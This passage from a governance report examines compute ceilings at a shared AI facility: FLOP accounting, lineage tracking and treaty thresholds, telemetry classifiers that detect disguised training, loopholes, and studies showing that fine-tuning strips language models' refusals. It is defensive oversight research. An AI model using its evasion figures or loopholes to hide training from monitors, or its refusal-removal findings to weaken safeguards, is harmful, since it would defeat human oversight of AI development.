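The token formula overestimates compute if someone enters the full weight count for a model that uses only some of its weights on each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion per token, so entering the full number gives an answer 18 times too high. The EU Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* also lists complex model designs as a difficulty in estimating compute.

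The chip formula depends on utilisation, which staff can only guess before a run starts, and on arithmetic precision. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers. A facility that assumed 16-bit arithmetic would therefore count only half the operations in an 8-bit run.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, recommends in *Measuring Training Compute* that every operation count the same whatever its precision, and the Commission counts this way too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty with a stricter rule, which would count either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Both rules give the same count for an 8-bit run, but the treaty would count a 32-bit run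 double. Few developers still train large models at 32 bits, so the facility could adopt the stricter rule with little effect on its users.

The Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%. That margin is reasonable for a developer filling in a form, but it could cause trouble between rival states. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and in the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of probable violations based on seismic estimates that experts disputed. A compute facility is in a better position to check compliance because it owns the machines and keeps their usage records. Staff could use the token formula to judge the application and the usage records to enforce the ceiling.

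### Thresholds in law and in draft treaties

The EU's compute thresholds trigger duties for developers but do not forbid training. The Commission treats a model as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The developer must then document the model and have a copyright policy. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its developer must also assess its dangers, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A weather model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP falls outside these rules because it can do little besides forecast the weather.

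The Commission based the 10²³ figure on models with about a billion weights. It changed an earlier figure after a public consultation, because the examples behind that figure included academic models that it decided the law was not meant to cover. The number depended largely on which examples the Commission chose, and a treaty body would face the same temptation to choose examples that suit its members.

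The revoked American order set its general reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, but *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that the order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted toward it.

Draft treaties go further. Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects AI far smarter than people to cause human extinction unless governments stop its development. They would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training above 10²³. Post-training here includes all further training of models that existed before the treaty. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need advance approval. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, kept these numbers.

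*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them set numerical compute thresholds for their bans, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Rule or proposal | Training FLOP | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, in force | 10²³ | Documentation and copyright duties for general-purpose models |
| EU AI Act, in force | 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk, with further duties |
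| US order of 2023, revoked | 10²⁶ | Report to the government |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²² | Approval and monitoring |
| | 10²³ | Ban on post-training |
| | 10²⁴ | Ban on all training |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal | 10²⁵ | Ban |
| Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals | 10²⁵ | Licence or monitoring |
| | 10²⁷ | Ban |

The medical university's request for about 10²⁴ FLOP would be legal in the EU and would not require approval under Miotti's or Aguirre's proposal. Under MIRI's draft, it would be right at the threshold for the general ban and ten times the limit for adapting an existing model.

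MIRI's draft also requires on-site inspectors from both the United States and China to approve each run above 10²² in writing. A Kenyan crop scientist using a pooled facility would therefore need the consent of two foreign governments for a run that size. In another version of the article, *Article IV* from If Anyone Builds It, an international agency approves runs instead, and 30 days of silence counts as approval, although the agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes. Approval by silence would be tolerable for checking the size of a run, which is mostly arithmetic, but it is riskier for weapons review.

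All these numbers are small compared with the largest recent runs. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts two models somewhat behind the leaders, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Outside estimates put xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times MIRI's proposed ban threshold. Developers publish little about their largest models, so estimates for the leading models of 2026 are scarcer and less certain. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, says the compute behind leading models doubles about every six months. If that held after Grok 4, the largest runs of late 2026 would exceed 10²⁷ FLOP.

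### What counts towards the total

Developers rarely finish a model in one run. They may train it, add new data months later, train it further by having it solve problems, and merge it with another model. The European Commission's general rule for the 10²⁵ threshold is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. That rule is harder to apply than either formula suggests.

Successive runs are the simplest case. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large initial training run, and everything the developer does to it later belongs to the same model. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues against counting fine-tuning, because the evidence linking compute to performance came from initial training, fine-tuning used comparatively little compute, and downstream firms often repeat it many times. The paper notes an exception, a small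 robotics model called Swift, whose fine-tuning took about twice as much compute as its initial training.

The argument that later training uses little compute has become weaker because of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. DeepSeek made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to V3, and MIRI's rounded figures are 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 and 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1. xAI has indicated that it spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on its initial training, so a ceiling that left out reinforcement learning could miss half of the compute used to train a model.

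The token formula also undercounts reinforcement learning. Suppose a model writes ten answers to each problem and then trains only on the best one. Writing takes about two operations per weight per token, so the real cost for each token kept is

10 × 2 + 6 = 26 operations per weight,

whereas the formula counts six. Staff should use the machines' records for such jobs and ask applicants how many answers they expect to generate and discard.

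Synthetic data, which is training data written by a model, raises the same issue. If the data are private, the Commission counts all the compute used to generate them, including samples the developer threw away. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission by a company or trade group in the German parliament's lobby register, objects that there is no direct connection between the compute spent generating data and the data in the final mixture. The objection is fair for a firm that generates data in many places for many purposes, but it is weaker at a shared facility, where every generating job would already have a project number.

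The Commission does not count compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can access, because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. A user of the facility could exploit this exemption by publishing the data they generate before training on it. The facility should count compute used to generate any data on its own machines, whether or not the data is published.

The Commission also excludes the compute used to train the parent model in distillation, a technique in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Counting it would be impractical because the web is now full of text written by very large models, so almost any new model would have to add their compute to its own total. But if the parent's compute is excluded, a model with a tiny total can have abilities that took 10²⁶ FLOP to create. The facility could leave the parent's compute out of the total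 and send the project to the review board whenever that compute exceeds the ceiling.

Experts also disagree about whether to count failed experiments. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) starts from the principle that developers should count all of a project's costs, while the Commission excludes purely diagnostic testing and research that contributes only through the lessons people learn from it. A facility can keep one total for the model, which should include only the work that shaped its weights, and another for the project, which should include everything. The project total matters because a long series of small trials can be research into better training methods, which is a separate concern.

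### Why the limit should follow the model

If the facility limits each job separately, a user can exceed any ceiling by splitting a training run into several jobs. Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP and a company submits ten jobs of 9 × 10²³ FLOP, each starting from the weights that the previous one saved. Each job is within the limit, but training the finished model takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, more than twice as much as DeepSeek-R1 took. On 5,000 chips, the ten jobs would take less than two months.

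The facility should therefore count compute across a model's lineage, the chain of earlier models from which its weights descend. Each set of weights would get an identifier, such as a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, and a running total of the compute used to train it. When the same group, a partner or a stranger trains the model further, the new version's total would be the old total plus the compute used in the later training.

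When groups merge models, staff should count each training run in the merged model's ancestry only once. Suppose a base model took 4 × 10²³ FLOP and two groups each trained a copy with another 10²³, for a total of 5 × 10²³ per model. If they average their weights into one model, adding the two totals gives 10²⁴ because it counts the base twice. The correct total is 6 × 10²³. Double-counting would make honest groups that cooperate hit the ceiling early.

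Strict lineage counting would start each existing model with its full historical total, so nobody could fine-tune a model that had already passed the ceiling. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and the weights of many are public. The medical university would have to build a worse model from scratch instead of fine-tuning one of these. To avoid this, Scher and colleagues propose a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training. A facility could copy it as an allowance for each older model, which would easily cover the university's 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

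The articles that set the limits in the draft treaty apply them to each run and give no rule for adding up successive runs. Read literally, they would let someone train an older model in twenty successive runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP each. The allowance should cover all training a model has received since the treaty took effect.

The EU's rule for modified models is even less suitable for a ceiling. A firm that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the firm can't find out or estimate the original's compute, it can use a fixed threshold instead, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives this threshold as a third of 10²³ FLOP for general-purpose models and a third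 of 10²⁵ FLOP for those with systemic risk.

A proportional rule allows the most extra training on the most powerful models. Anyone could add up to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model without becoming its provider, but only 10²³ to a model the size of GPT-3. The test also seems to treat each modifier separately. Four firms that each added 30% of the original compute would more than double the model's total, and none would take on new duties. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the rule binds only firms that modify another developer's model, since the original developer's later work counts as part of the same model. These choices make sense for a law that assigns paperwork, since the Commission wanted to spare most businesses that adapt a model from it.

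Lineage counting is accurate only if the record of where a model came from is complete. If a user takes weights out of the facility, trains them on other machines and brings them back as a new model, the running total will be too low unless the user declares the outside training. The next section covers how staff might detect undeclared training.

### Chips, days and network speed

Some limits are easier to enforce than a FLOP total. The facility could cap the number of chips a user gets, the length of a job or the speed of the network between chips.

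A cap on chips is the easiest limit to apply because the facility's scheduling software never assigns more than the cap. But a small cluster can eventually do the work of a large one, so a cap mostly delays a violation, which may be enough if inspectors are looking for one. *How to Catch a GPU* lists a proposal by Miotti that bans clusters faster than 10¹⁹ FLOP a second, roughly 10,000 H100s. A cluster of that size would need more than three years at full speed to reach the same proposal's ban threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP. Aguirre's proposal allows 10²⁰ FLOP a second, which would cut the time to 116 days.

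MIRI's draft sets the most restrictive figure. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s doing 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. The draft also counts memory, to stop people from spreading a run over many small clusters. Under a treaty with this limit, a university laboratory with 20 H100s would have to move the chips or its work to a monitored site, which could be a private data centre or a pooled facility.

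A time limit alone does little to limit compute, because a large enough cluster can finish a big run in hours. Combined with a cap on chips, it does limit the total, because a run cannot use more compute than chips × peak speed × seconds. The facility could use this product as the ceiling without estimating utilisation, but honest users would then get only a third to a half of the compute it nominally allows. Time limits are more useful for prompting reviews. A user whose job ends after 30 days has to come back, and staff can then check the lineage's total compute before granting another month.

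A cap on network speed separates training from inference better than the other caps. When groups of chips train a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights, they ordinarily have to combine about 1,120 gigabits of corrections to those weights after every step. Sending the corrections once takes 45 seconds over a 25 Gbit/s link, but only about a third of a second over the 3,200 Gbit/s links common in servers with eight H100s. A training step often takes a few seconds, so the slow link would leave the chips idle most of the time, but it would barely slow a service that answers doctors' questions.

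According to Ansari, the revoked American order's reporting rule covered clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second with links faster than 100 Gbit/s. MIRI's draft uses a link speed of 25 Gbit/s to decide when separate machines count as one cluster.

Network caps are becoming less effective because researchers have developed methods in which groups of chips train separately and combine their work only every few hundred steps. With 500 five-second steps between exchanges, a 45-second transfer adds less than 2% to the training time. Network caps also slow weather and fluid simulations, which need fast links but don't train models. The facility could apply the caps only to a section of machines reserved for inference.

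A FLOP ceiling on the lineage should be the main rule because it is the only one of the four that stays the same however a user divides the work among chips, months and groups. The others are useful backups. For example, if somebody tampers with the FLOP count, a chip cap still limits how fast the damage can grow.

### Choosing and revising the number

The treaty would set the maximum ceiling, and the facility could choose a lower one. MIRI acknowledges that a high threshold is easier to enforce, since a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more conspicuous than one of 10²⁴ on 1,000. A facility that controls its own machines doesn't have this difficulty detecting smaller runs, so it can set a lower ceiling than inspectors could enforce worldwide.

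To choose the ceiling, the facility or the treaty's technical body would first list the abilities that members want to keep out of new models, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon or doing AI research without supervision. Testers would then identify which existing models have any of these abilities and look for the one trained with the least compute. The compute needed to reach the same ability will probably fall before the next review, so the ceiling should be below that model's training compute by at least the expected fall. MIRI cites research suggesting that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year, and suspects that the recent trend is faster.

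Suppose the smallest worrying model used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing by three gives about 1.7 × 10²⁴, and rounding down for caution gives 10²⁴. The true figure may be quite different, because MIRI did not derive its own 10²⁴ this way. MIRI argues that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, so it chose a number below the compute used by current frontier models, which it does not think are dangerous yet.

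The body should then test the proposed ceiling against the previous year's applications. If the ceiling would block useful projects, granting exceptions is better than raising it for everyone. MIRI's draft allows exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety testing, even above its ban threshold. In the other version of the article, exceptions require a two-thirds vote of the governing council.

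Each approved project would also get its own ceiling, set at either the compute the applicant can justify plus 30% for estimation errors, or the compute remaining under the lineage limit, whichever is smaller. If the medical university planned 20 trial runs before the final one, its 500 chips would need about 12 hours in total. Even a much more ambitious plan to train on 100 billion tokens of medical papers would take 4 × 10²² operations, less than half the allowance for an older model. The university would therefore need to explain its request for 60 days much better or accept a much smaller allocation.

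The ceiling will need regular revision. EU law lets the Commission change the 10²⁵ threshold but sets no timetable for doing so. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had asked for one. If the EU's threshold stays fixed, it will cover more ordinary models as developers use more compute. A fixed ceiling in a treaty would instead allow increasingly capable models as training methods improve.

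A fixed date for reviewing the ceiling would help. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a draft treaty by Miotti and Wasil would have member states meet in Geneva at least once a year to reconsider the threshold. Emergencies need a faster process. In MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council's initial members are the United States and China, and either can veto the change.

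A pooled facility could use the same 30-day power, but only to lower the ceiling, and let a majority of members extend it. Raising the ceiling should require two-thirds of members. If members miss the annual deadline, the old ceiling would stay in force, but the facility would approve no new runs in the top tenth of the permitted range until they agree. This would put some pressure on both sides to settle without giving either side the outcome it wanted.

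The weakest assumption behind any compute ceiling is that a model trained with little compute can't be very dangerous. Testers can find the smallest model known to be dangerous, but they can't rule out that an unpublished method could produce a smaller one. Small biological models already break the assumption, which is why they need expert review. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes another gap. An ability that would normally need 10²⁶ FLOP of training may need only 10²⁴ if the finished model samples many answers or reasons at greater length, and no existing threshold covers inference. MIRI describes its limit as a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to produce superintelligence.

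The facility can at least collect evidence on whether the ceiling is still low enough. It should test every model trained near the ceiling, with ample inference compute, and compare the results with those of same-sized models from the year before. A sharp rise in capability would be a reason to use the emergency power without waiting for the annual review.

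## Checking that a run matches its declaration

A compute ceiling works only if staff can tell when a job differs from the one its owner declared. Staff can start with measurements that a data centre already makes, because reading every user's code would take too many people and would expose company secrets and patients' records.

### What staff can see without reading code

The scheduling software records how many chips each account reserved and for how long. Network switches count the data passing between servers, and electricity meters show how much power each rack draws. Counters on each chip record figures such as how busy it is, its memory use and its temperature. According to Ansari, cloud firms already collect much of this information for billing and fraud detection.

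Arithmetic alone can reveal some mismatches. The medical university asked for 720,000 chip-hours, but its fine-tuning, including 20 trial runs, would occupy 500 chips for about 12 hours, or 6,000 chip-hours. Scher and Thiergart (2024) call this kind of check compute accounting in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey published by MIRI. The operator adds up the work it can explain and checks whether enough chip time is left over for a forbidden run. They warn that the totals may not match because chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared at 10²⁵ operations might take 1.5 × 10²⁵. A 50% gap can therefore be innocent, but the university asked for 120 times what its plan needs.

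Staff can't use arithmetic to catch a user who reserves a plausible number of chips for the declared job and then runs a different one. They need workload classification, which means inferring from measurements what kind of job is running.

### Why jobs leave different traces

Training proceeds in steps. In each one, the chip makes predictions, calculates how to correct the model's weights, and then updates them. Memory speed limits the update, so the chip briefly draws less current in every step. In a large run, all the chips also exchange their corrections at about the same time, so network traffic pulses at the same rhythm.

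During inference, reading a prompt keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, while writing the answer depends more on memory speed and draws less power. A service for doctors would also be busier in the daytime than at night, and its groups of chips would exchange little data.

A weather simulation also runs in steps, so a regular rhythm doesn't prove that a job is training a model. But a simulation's chips typically exchange data with those handling neighbouring parts of the map, often use more precise arithmetic than AI jobs do, and regularly write large files to storage.

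A single average is a poor guide to whether a run matches its declaration. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, measured how much arithmetic 286 versions of non-training work did for every byte they moved to or from memory. About 35% fell within the range typical of training. Processing prompts was one of these cases, because it is nearly the same calculation as the first part of a training step. Classifiers therefore look at how measurements change over time.

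Energy use is harder to disguise, because training on a piece of text takes about three times as much arithmetic as running a model over it. A facility that hosts a model can count the text going in and out. If the service uses three times the energy that this traffic should require, staff have reason to investigate.

### Three experiments from 2026

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a newer version of the H100. They ran 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, each in one inference mode and three training modes, and 25 non-AI workloads. They made ten five-second recordings of each workload, 930 in total. A random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI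 work. It classified 97% of recordings correctly on language models it had not been trained on, whereas labelling every recording as training would have been correct for 55%.

The result is limited evidence for a facility full of scientists, because the non-AI workloads were an idle chip and small test programs, such as sorting and matrix multiplication, rather than real simulations. The inference jobs processed prompts but generated no text. The study therefore doesn't show whether a climate model or a busy chat service would be easier or harder to recognise.

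Rahman and Tajdari used the chip's own counters instead of a probe, reading nine of them once a second during about 1,400 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate at telling training from everything else. It recognised 98.9% of the training samples and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the others as training. They used at most eight chips at a time and did not test a service with many simultaneous users. Rahman works at MIRI, whose draft treaty would depend on this kind of detection, but the pair published their workload code and invited others to defeat the classifier.

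In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current of an H200 doing only permitted work (generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle) and built a monitor that treated anything different as suspicious. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work and detected hidden training after a median of three seconds, even though it had no examples of training to learn from. The model he used had only 168 million weights.

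All three studies also tried to disguise training as something else, with these results:

| Study | Disguised training detected |
|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | At least 99% for three kinds of disguise new to the classifier; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 95% on average for disguises new to the classifier; 43–87% when the evader had studied an earlier version of it; at least 99.6% when training used several chips |
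| Kimpson | At least 99.9% of five-second samples, and all 188 hidden episodes |

Kimpson did not test an evader who adapted to his monitor, so his figures may be the most optimistic. The strong result for several chips is the most relevant to a compute ceiling, because nobody can train a frontier-scale model on one chip. Rahman and Tajdari call the single-chip case much less important, which is right for frontier models. But some hazardous biological models need only a handful of chips, where detection is weaker.

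Kimpson's method depends on a complete record of the permitted work. When he left idle time out of the recordings, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Staff would quickly notice such a mistake. If the recordings contain training, however, the monitor can fail to raise an alarm for hidden training. Kimpson suggests occasionally running known training to check that the alarm sounds, though he found that some faulty monitors pass this test.

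### How ready the methods are

Scher and Thiergart estimated how feasible each verification method was and how long it would take to develop, counting from November 2024. They assumed the adversary was a well-funded state.

| Method | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of what each chip did | High | Under 1 year |
| Slow network links between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
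| Recorded signatures of approved work | High | Under 2 years |
| Measuring how busy chips are | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Compute accounting | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Re-running part of a declared job | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Chips that can only do inference | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Tamper-proof processors that monitor AI chips | Medium | 2–5 years |

A highly rated method can still be easy to fool. Scher and Thiergart thought a state could probably defeat most simple measurements if it accepted training about 20% slower. They were more confident in signatures, provided inspectors could briefly read the code while recording them. Kimpson's experiment two years later was an early test of that idea on a single chip, so the estimate of under two years for signatures looks optimistic for a whole data centre.

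In April 2026, Ansari similarly rated workload classification as ready for use where customers cooperate, but as needing more engineering where they try to evade it. At the time, Ansari knew of no published study that gave a false alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Kimpson has since reported a rate, but it is based on a single false alarm, which is too little evidence for a reliable estimate.

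Re-running matters most to a facility because it can distinguish one training run from another. A user who declares medical fine-tuning but trains a rival chatbot would still appear to be training a model, as declared. Staff could start from one saved version of the model, repeat the declared training on the declared data, and check whether the resulting weights match those of a later saved version. They need to repeat only a small part of the job, but the user must save the job's state and settings as it runs.

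### Why training and inference may become harder to tell apart

Reinforcement learning already mixes training and inference. In the previous section's example, writing answers took 20 of the 26 operations per weight, so a correctly declared training job spent about three-quarters of its compute on inference. A classifier using a few seconds of data from that job could reasonably label it as either training or inference.

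Models that keep learning while they serve users would make training even harder to distinguish from inference. So would training methods in which groups of chips exchange results only occasionally, since they remove some of the network traffic that now identifies a large run. Scher and Thiergart expect re-running and code inspection to remain effective through such changes more than power or network measurements, which depend on how developers train models today.

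The distinction between training and inference may also become less useful. Ansari argues that limits on compute have focused on training because models gained their abilities there. Since longer reasoning can add to those abilities after training, staff could not judge whether a job was safe from a correct "inference" label alone. They would also need to know which model was running and how much compute it was using.

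### Three hundred false alarms

Suppose the facility runs 10,000 jobs a month, of which five are prohibited, and its classifier makes 3% errors in both directions. It would flag

0.97 × 5 ≈ 5 prohibited jobs and 0.03 × 9,995 ≈ 300 harmless ones.

Fewer than 2% of the flags would be correct. If the facility automatically stopped every flagged job, it would interrupt about 60 honest users for each real offender. A research group that submitted ten harmless jobs a month would have a 26% chance of at least one interruption, assuming the errors were independent.

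Staff could still check all 305 cases. At two hours each, this would take 610 hours a month, the work of about four full-time staff. Without a classifier, they would have to pick jobs at random and check about 4,500 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five. The classifier is therefore useful for choosing which jobs to check, but it is far too unreliable to be a basis for punishing anyone.

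Real monitoring is more complicated than this calculation because Rahman and Tajdari measured their error rate on 30-second samples. A harmless job that runs for a day contains 2,880 samples, so a 3% error rate would produce about 86 false flags. Staff should therefore judge the whole job rather than each sample. False alarms also multiply with the number of chips. If Kimpson's rate of one false alarm in 8.8 hours held for every chip, the university's 500 chips would set off nearly 1,400 alarms a day. His false alarm happened while the chip was idle, though, which the facility's scheduling software would show.

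Declarations reduce the number of jobs that staff must investigate. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 jobs are openly declared as training. If a classifier labels them as training, there is no mismatch, and staff can check their size by compute accounting instead. The other 7,000 jobs produce about 210 false flags, which staff can check against a second measurement, such as network traffic. If this second test clears 80% of the harmless jobs, which is a guess, 42 remain alongside four or five real cases, and one person can investigate them all. Only about six harmless jobs would remain if the two tests made unrelated mistakes, but an unusual program may well cause errors in both.

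Repeated false alarms are the easiest to fix. Once staff have confirmed that an odd-looking fluid simulation is harmless, they can record its signature and stop flagging it. This method would suit the narrow permitted list proposed earlier for routine work, because a program that forecasts rainfall the same way every night has a stable signature. It would be less useful for a research group that rewrites its code every week, because the signature would keep changing.

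Staff could look for jobs the classifier misses by checking 100 unflagged jobs at random each month, or about 1%. A user who ran one well-disguised job a month would have only an 11% chance of being picked within a year, so random checks are a weak defence on their own. They are mainly useful for estimating how often the classifier is wrong. Every large job deserves a check. At 40% of peak speed, a run of 10²³ FLOP takes about 70,000 H100 chip-hours, so a 75,000-chip site could fit fewer than 800 such jobs into a month even if it ran nothing else.

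### From a flag to a suspension

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describe how inspectors could respond to ambiguous evidence. They begin with a request for clarification and go as far as switching off whole clusters during an investigation. A facility could adapt their list as follows:

1. The user receives an automatic message and has two working days to explain the mismatch or correct the declaration. The job continues, but its weights may not leave the site.
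2. If the explanation is unconvincing, staff measure the job more closely, look at the group's other jobs and call the project leader.
3. A reviewer reads the code and logs on site, or re-runs part of the job.
4. Staff save the job's state and pause it. If the reviewer then clears the user, the job resumes from the same point and the facility gives back the lost time.
5. If the user refuses to cooperate, or the reviewer confirms a violation, the facility suspends the project and, in serious cases, the whole group.

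Staff should be able to skip steps when a job is using compute quickly. If the ceiling is 10²⁴ FLOP, a job on 500 chips running at 40% of peak would use less than 4% of it during the two days allowed for an explanation. A job on 50,000 chips would reach the ceiling in about 14 hours, so staff should pause it first and ask for an explanation afterwards. For small biological models, staff should hold the weights instead, because a 500-chip job could finish training one in 18 hours, before anyone had replied to the message.

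Pausing a job does little harm if staff can save its state, but a suspension can ruin a project. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve enforcement actions. The facility could let one duty officer pause a job for up to three days, and require two officials from different member states to approve any longer pause. That would make it harder for one government to use a vague alarm against a rival's scientists.

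Baker and colleagues also consider partial penalties to deter someone from committing many small violations that are each too ambiguous to punish. The facility could reduce a group's allocation after several unexplained mismatches. It should not count flags that the group has explained, since a laboratory running 100 harmless jobs a year would get about three flags by chance.

### Why it helps to own the machines

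Baker and colleagues wrote mainly about an inspector checking another state's data centres, which is harder than checking runs in a shared facility. The operator controls the software that reports the chips' measurements and could falsify them. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe avoids that problem, but somebody has to install it and probably watch over it on site. The state might also have data centres it never declared. Re-running a job requires computers that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart consider one of the main obstacles.

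At a pooled facility, the user controls only the programs in the job. Staff control the operating system, the network and the scheduling software, so a user cannot easily change the chips' readings. Staff can require a declaration before a job starts, record signatures on the chips that will run it, and use the same chips for re-runs. For a hosted model, staff also choose the software. They can also check a chip's activity with an outside meter. In tests on one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari found that some disguised jobs caused extra power use that the chip's counters missed but a wall-socket meter recorded.

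These advantages disappear if the facility's staff are dishonest or the host government puts pressure on them. The other members should therefore have their own inspectors on site and measuring equipment that the host can't alter. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record the time and a cryptographic fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre. The operator, in this case the facility, would later have to show that its declared jobs account for that traffic. The proposal doesn't cover which jobs should be allowed.

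### What still escapes

Small violations are hard to find even on machines the facility owns. Baker and colleagues limit most of their methods to work that occupies thousands of chips for months, because the power used by smaller jobs can fall within the margin of measurement error. A pooled facility has better records, but a few unauthorised hours in a two-month project could still look like a failed experiment.

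On-site measurements cannot detect training that happened elsewhere. If a user takes weights away and brings them back changed, staff can compare them with every model in the lineage record. If the weights are still close to those of a registered model, they probably descend from it. Staff can also test whether the model is much better than its declared compute would suggest, and ask for enough of the outside training records to re-run part of that training. A user who built a new model elsewhere and kept no records can defeat all of these checks, and the facility should then refuse to train the model further.

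The largest gap in these checks is that they can't show a run's purpose. If the university trains its toxicity model exactly as declared, with the approved data and number of chips, the power draw, network traffic and code will be the same whether a drug developer or a poisoner later uses the model. Re-running the job would confirm that the declaration was true.

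## Fine-tuning hosted models

A fine-tuning job can match its declaration, stay far below the compute ceiling and still produce a dangerous model, because it starts with all of the parent model's capabilities. Even a job as small as the medical university's can weaken the model's refusals of dangerous requests or add specialist skills that the parent lacked.

### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

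Before releasing a model, developers usually train it to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for instructions on making a weapon. This safety training changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether safety training survives fine-tuning. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune only through OpenAI's paid service, and the smallest Llama 2 chat model, whose weights Meta had published. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The table shows the share of answers graded 5.

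| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca, an ordinary instruction data set | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another ordinary data set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The ten-example job on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. The last two rows matter more to a facility whose users are mostly honest, because nobody in those experiments was trying to make the model less safe.

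Newer work has found similar safety losses in medical models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that after a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights was fine-tuned on harmless medical questions, between 33% and 38% of the harmful requests in three safety tests succeeded. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares medical models with their parent models and finds no significant safety benefit overall, so a hospital can't assume that a model trained on medicine will be careful. The loss isn't inevitable, though. The UltraMedical family was consistently safer than its parents, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe.

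### How much skill fine-tuning can add

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it studied how dangerous an attacker could make the model by training it further. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars and OpenAI's own training methods. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained it to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking.

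In biology, the altered model scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one test and lower on the others. On separate tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek-R1 with web access. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Most of its gains came from no longer refusing and from using the web. In hacking, where the original model hadn't refused the test tasks, the extra training made little difference. Neither version could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

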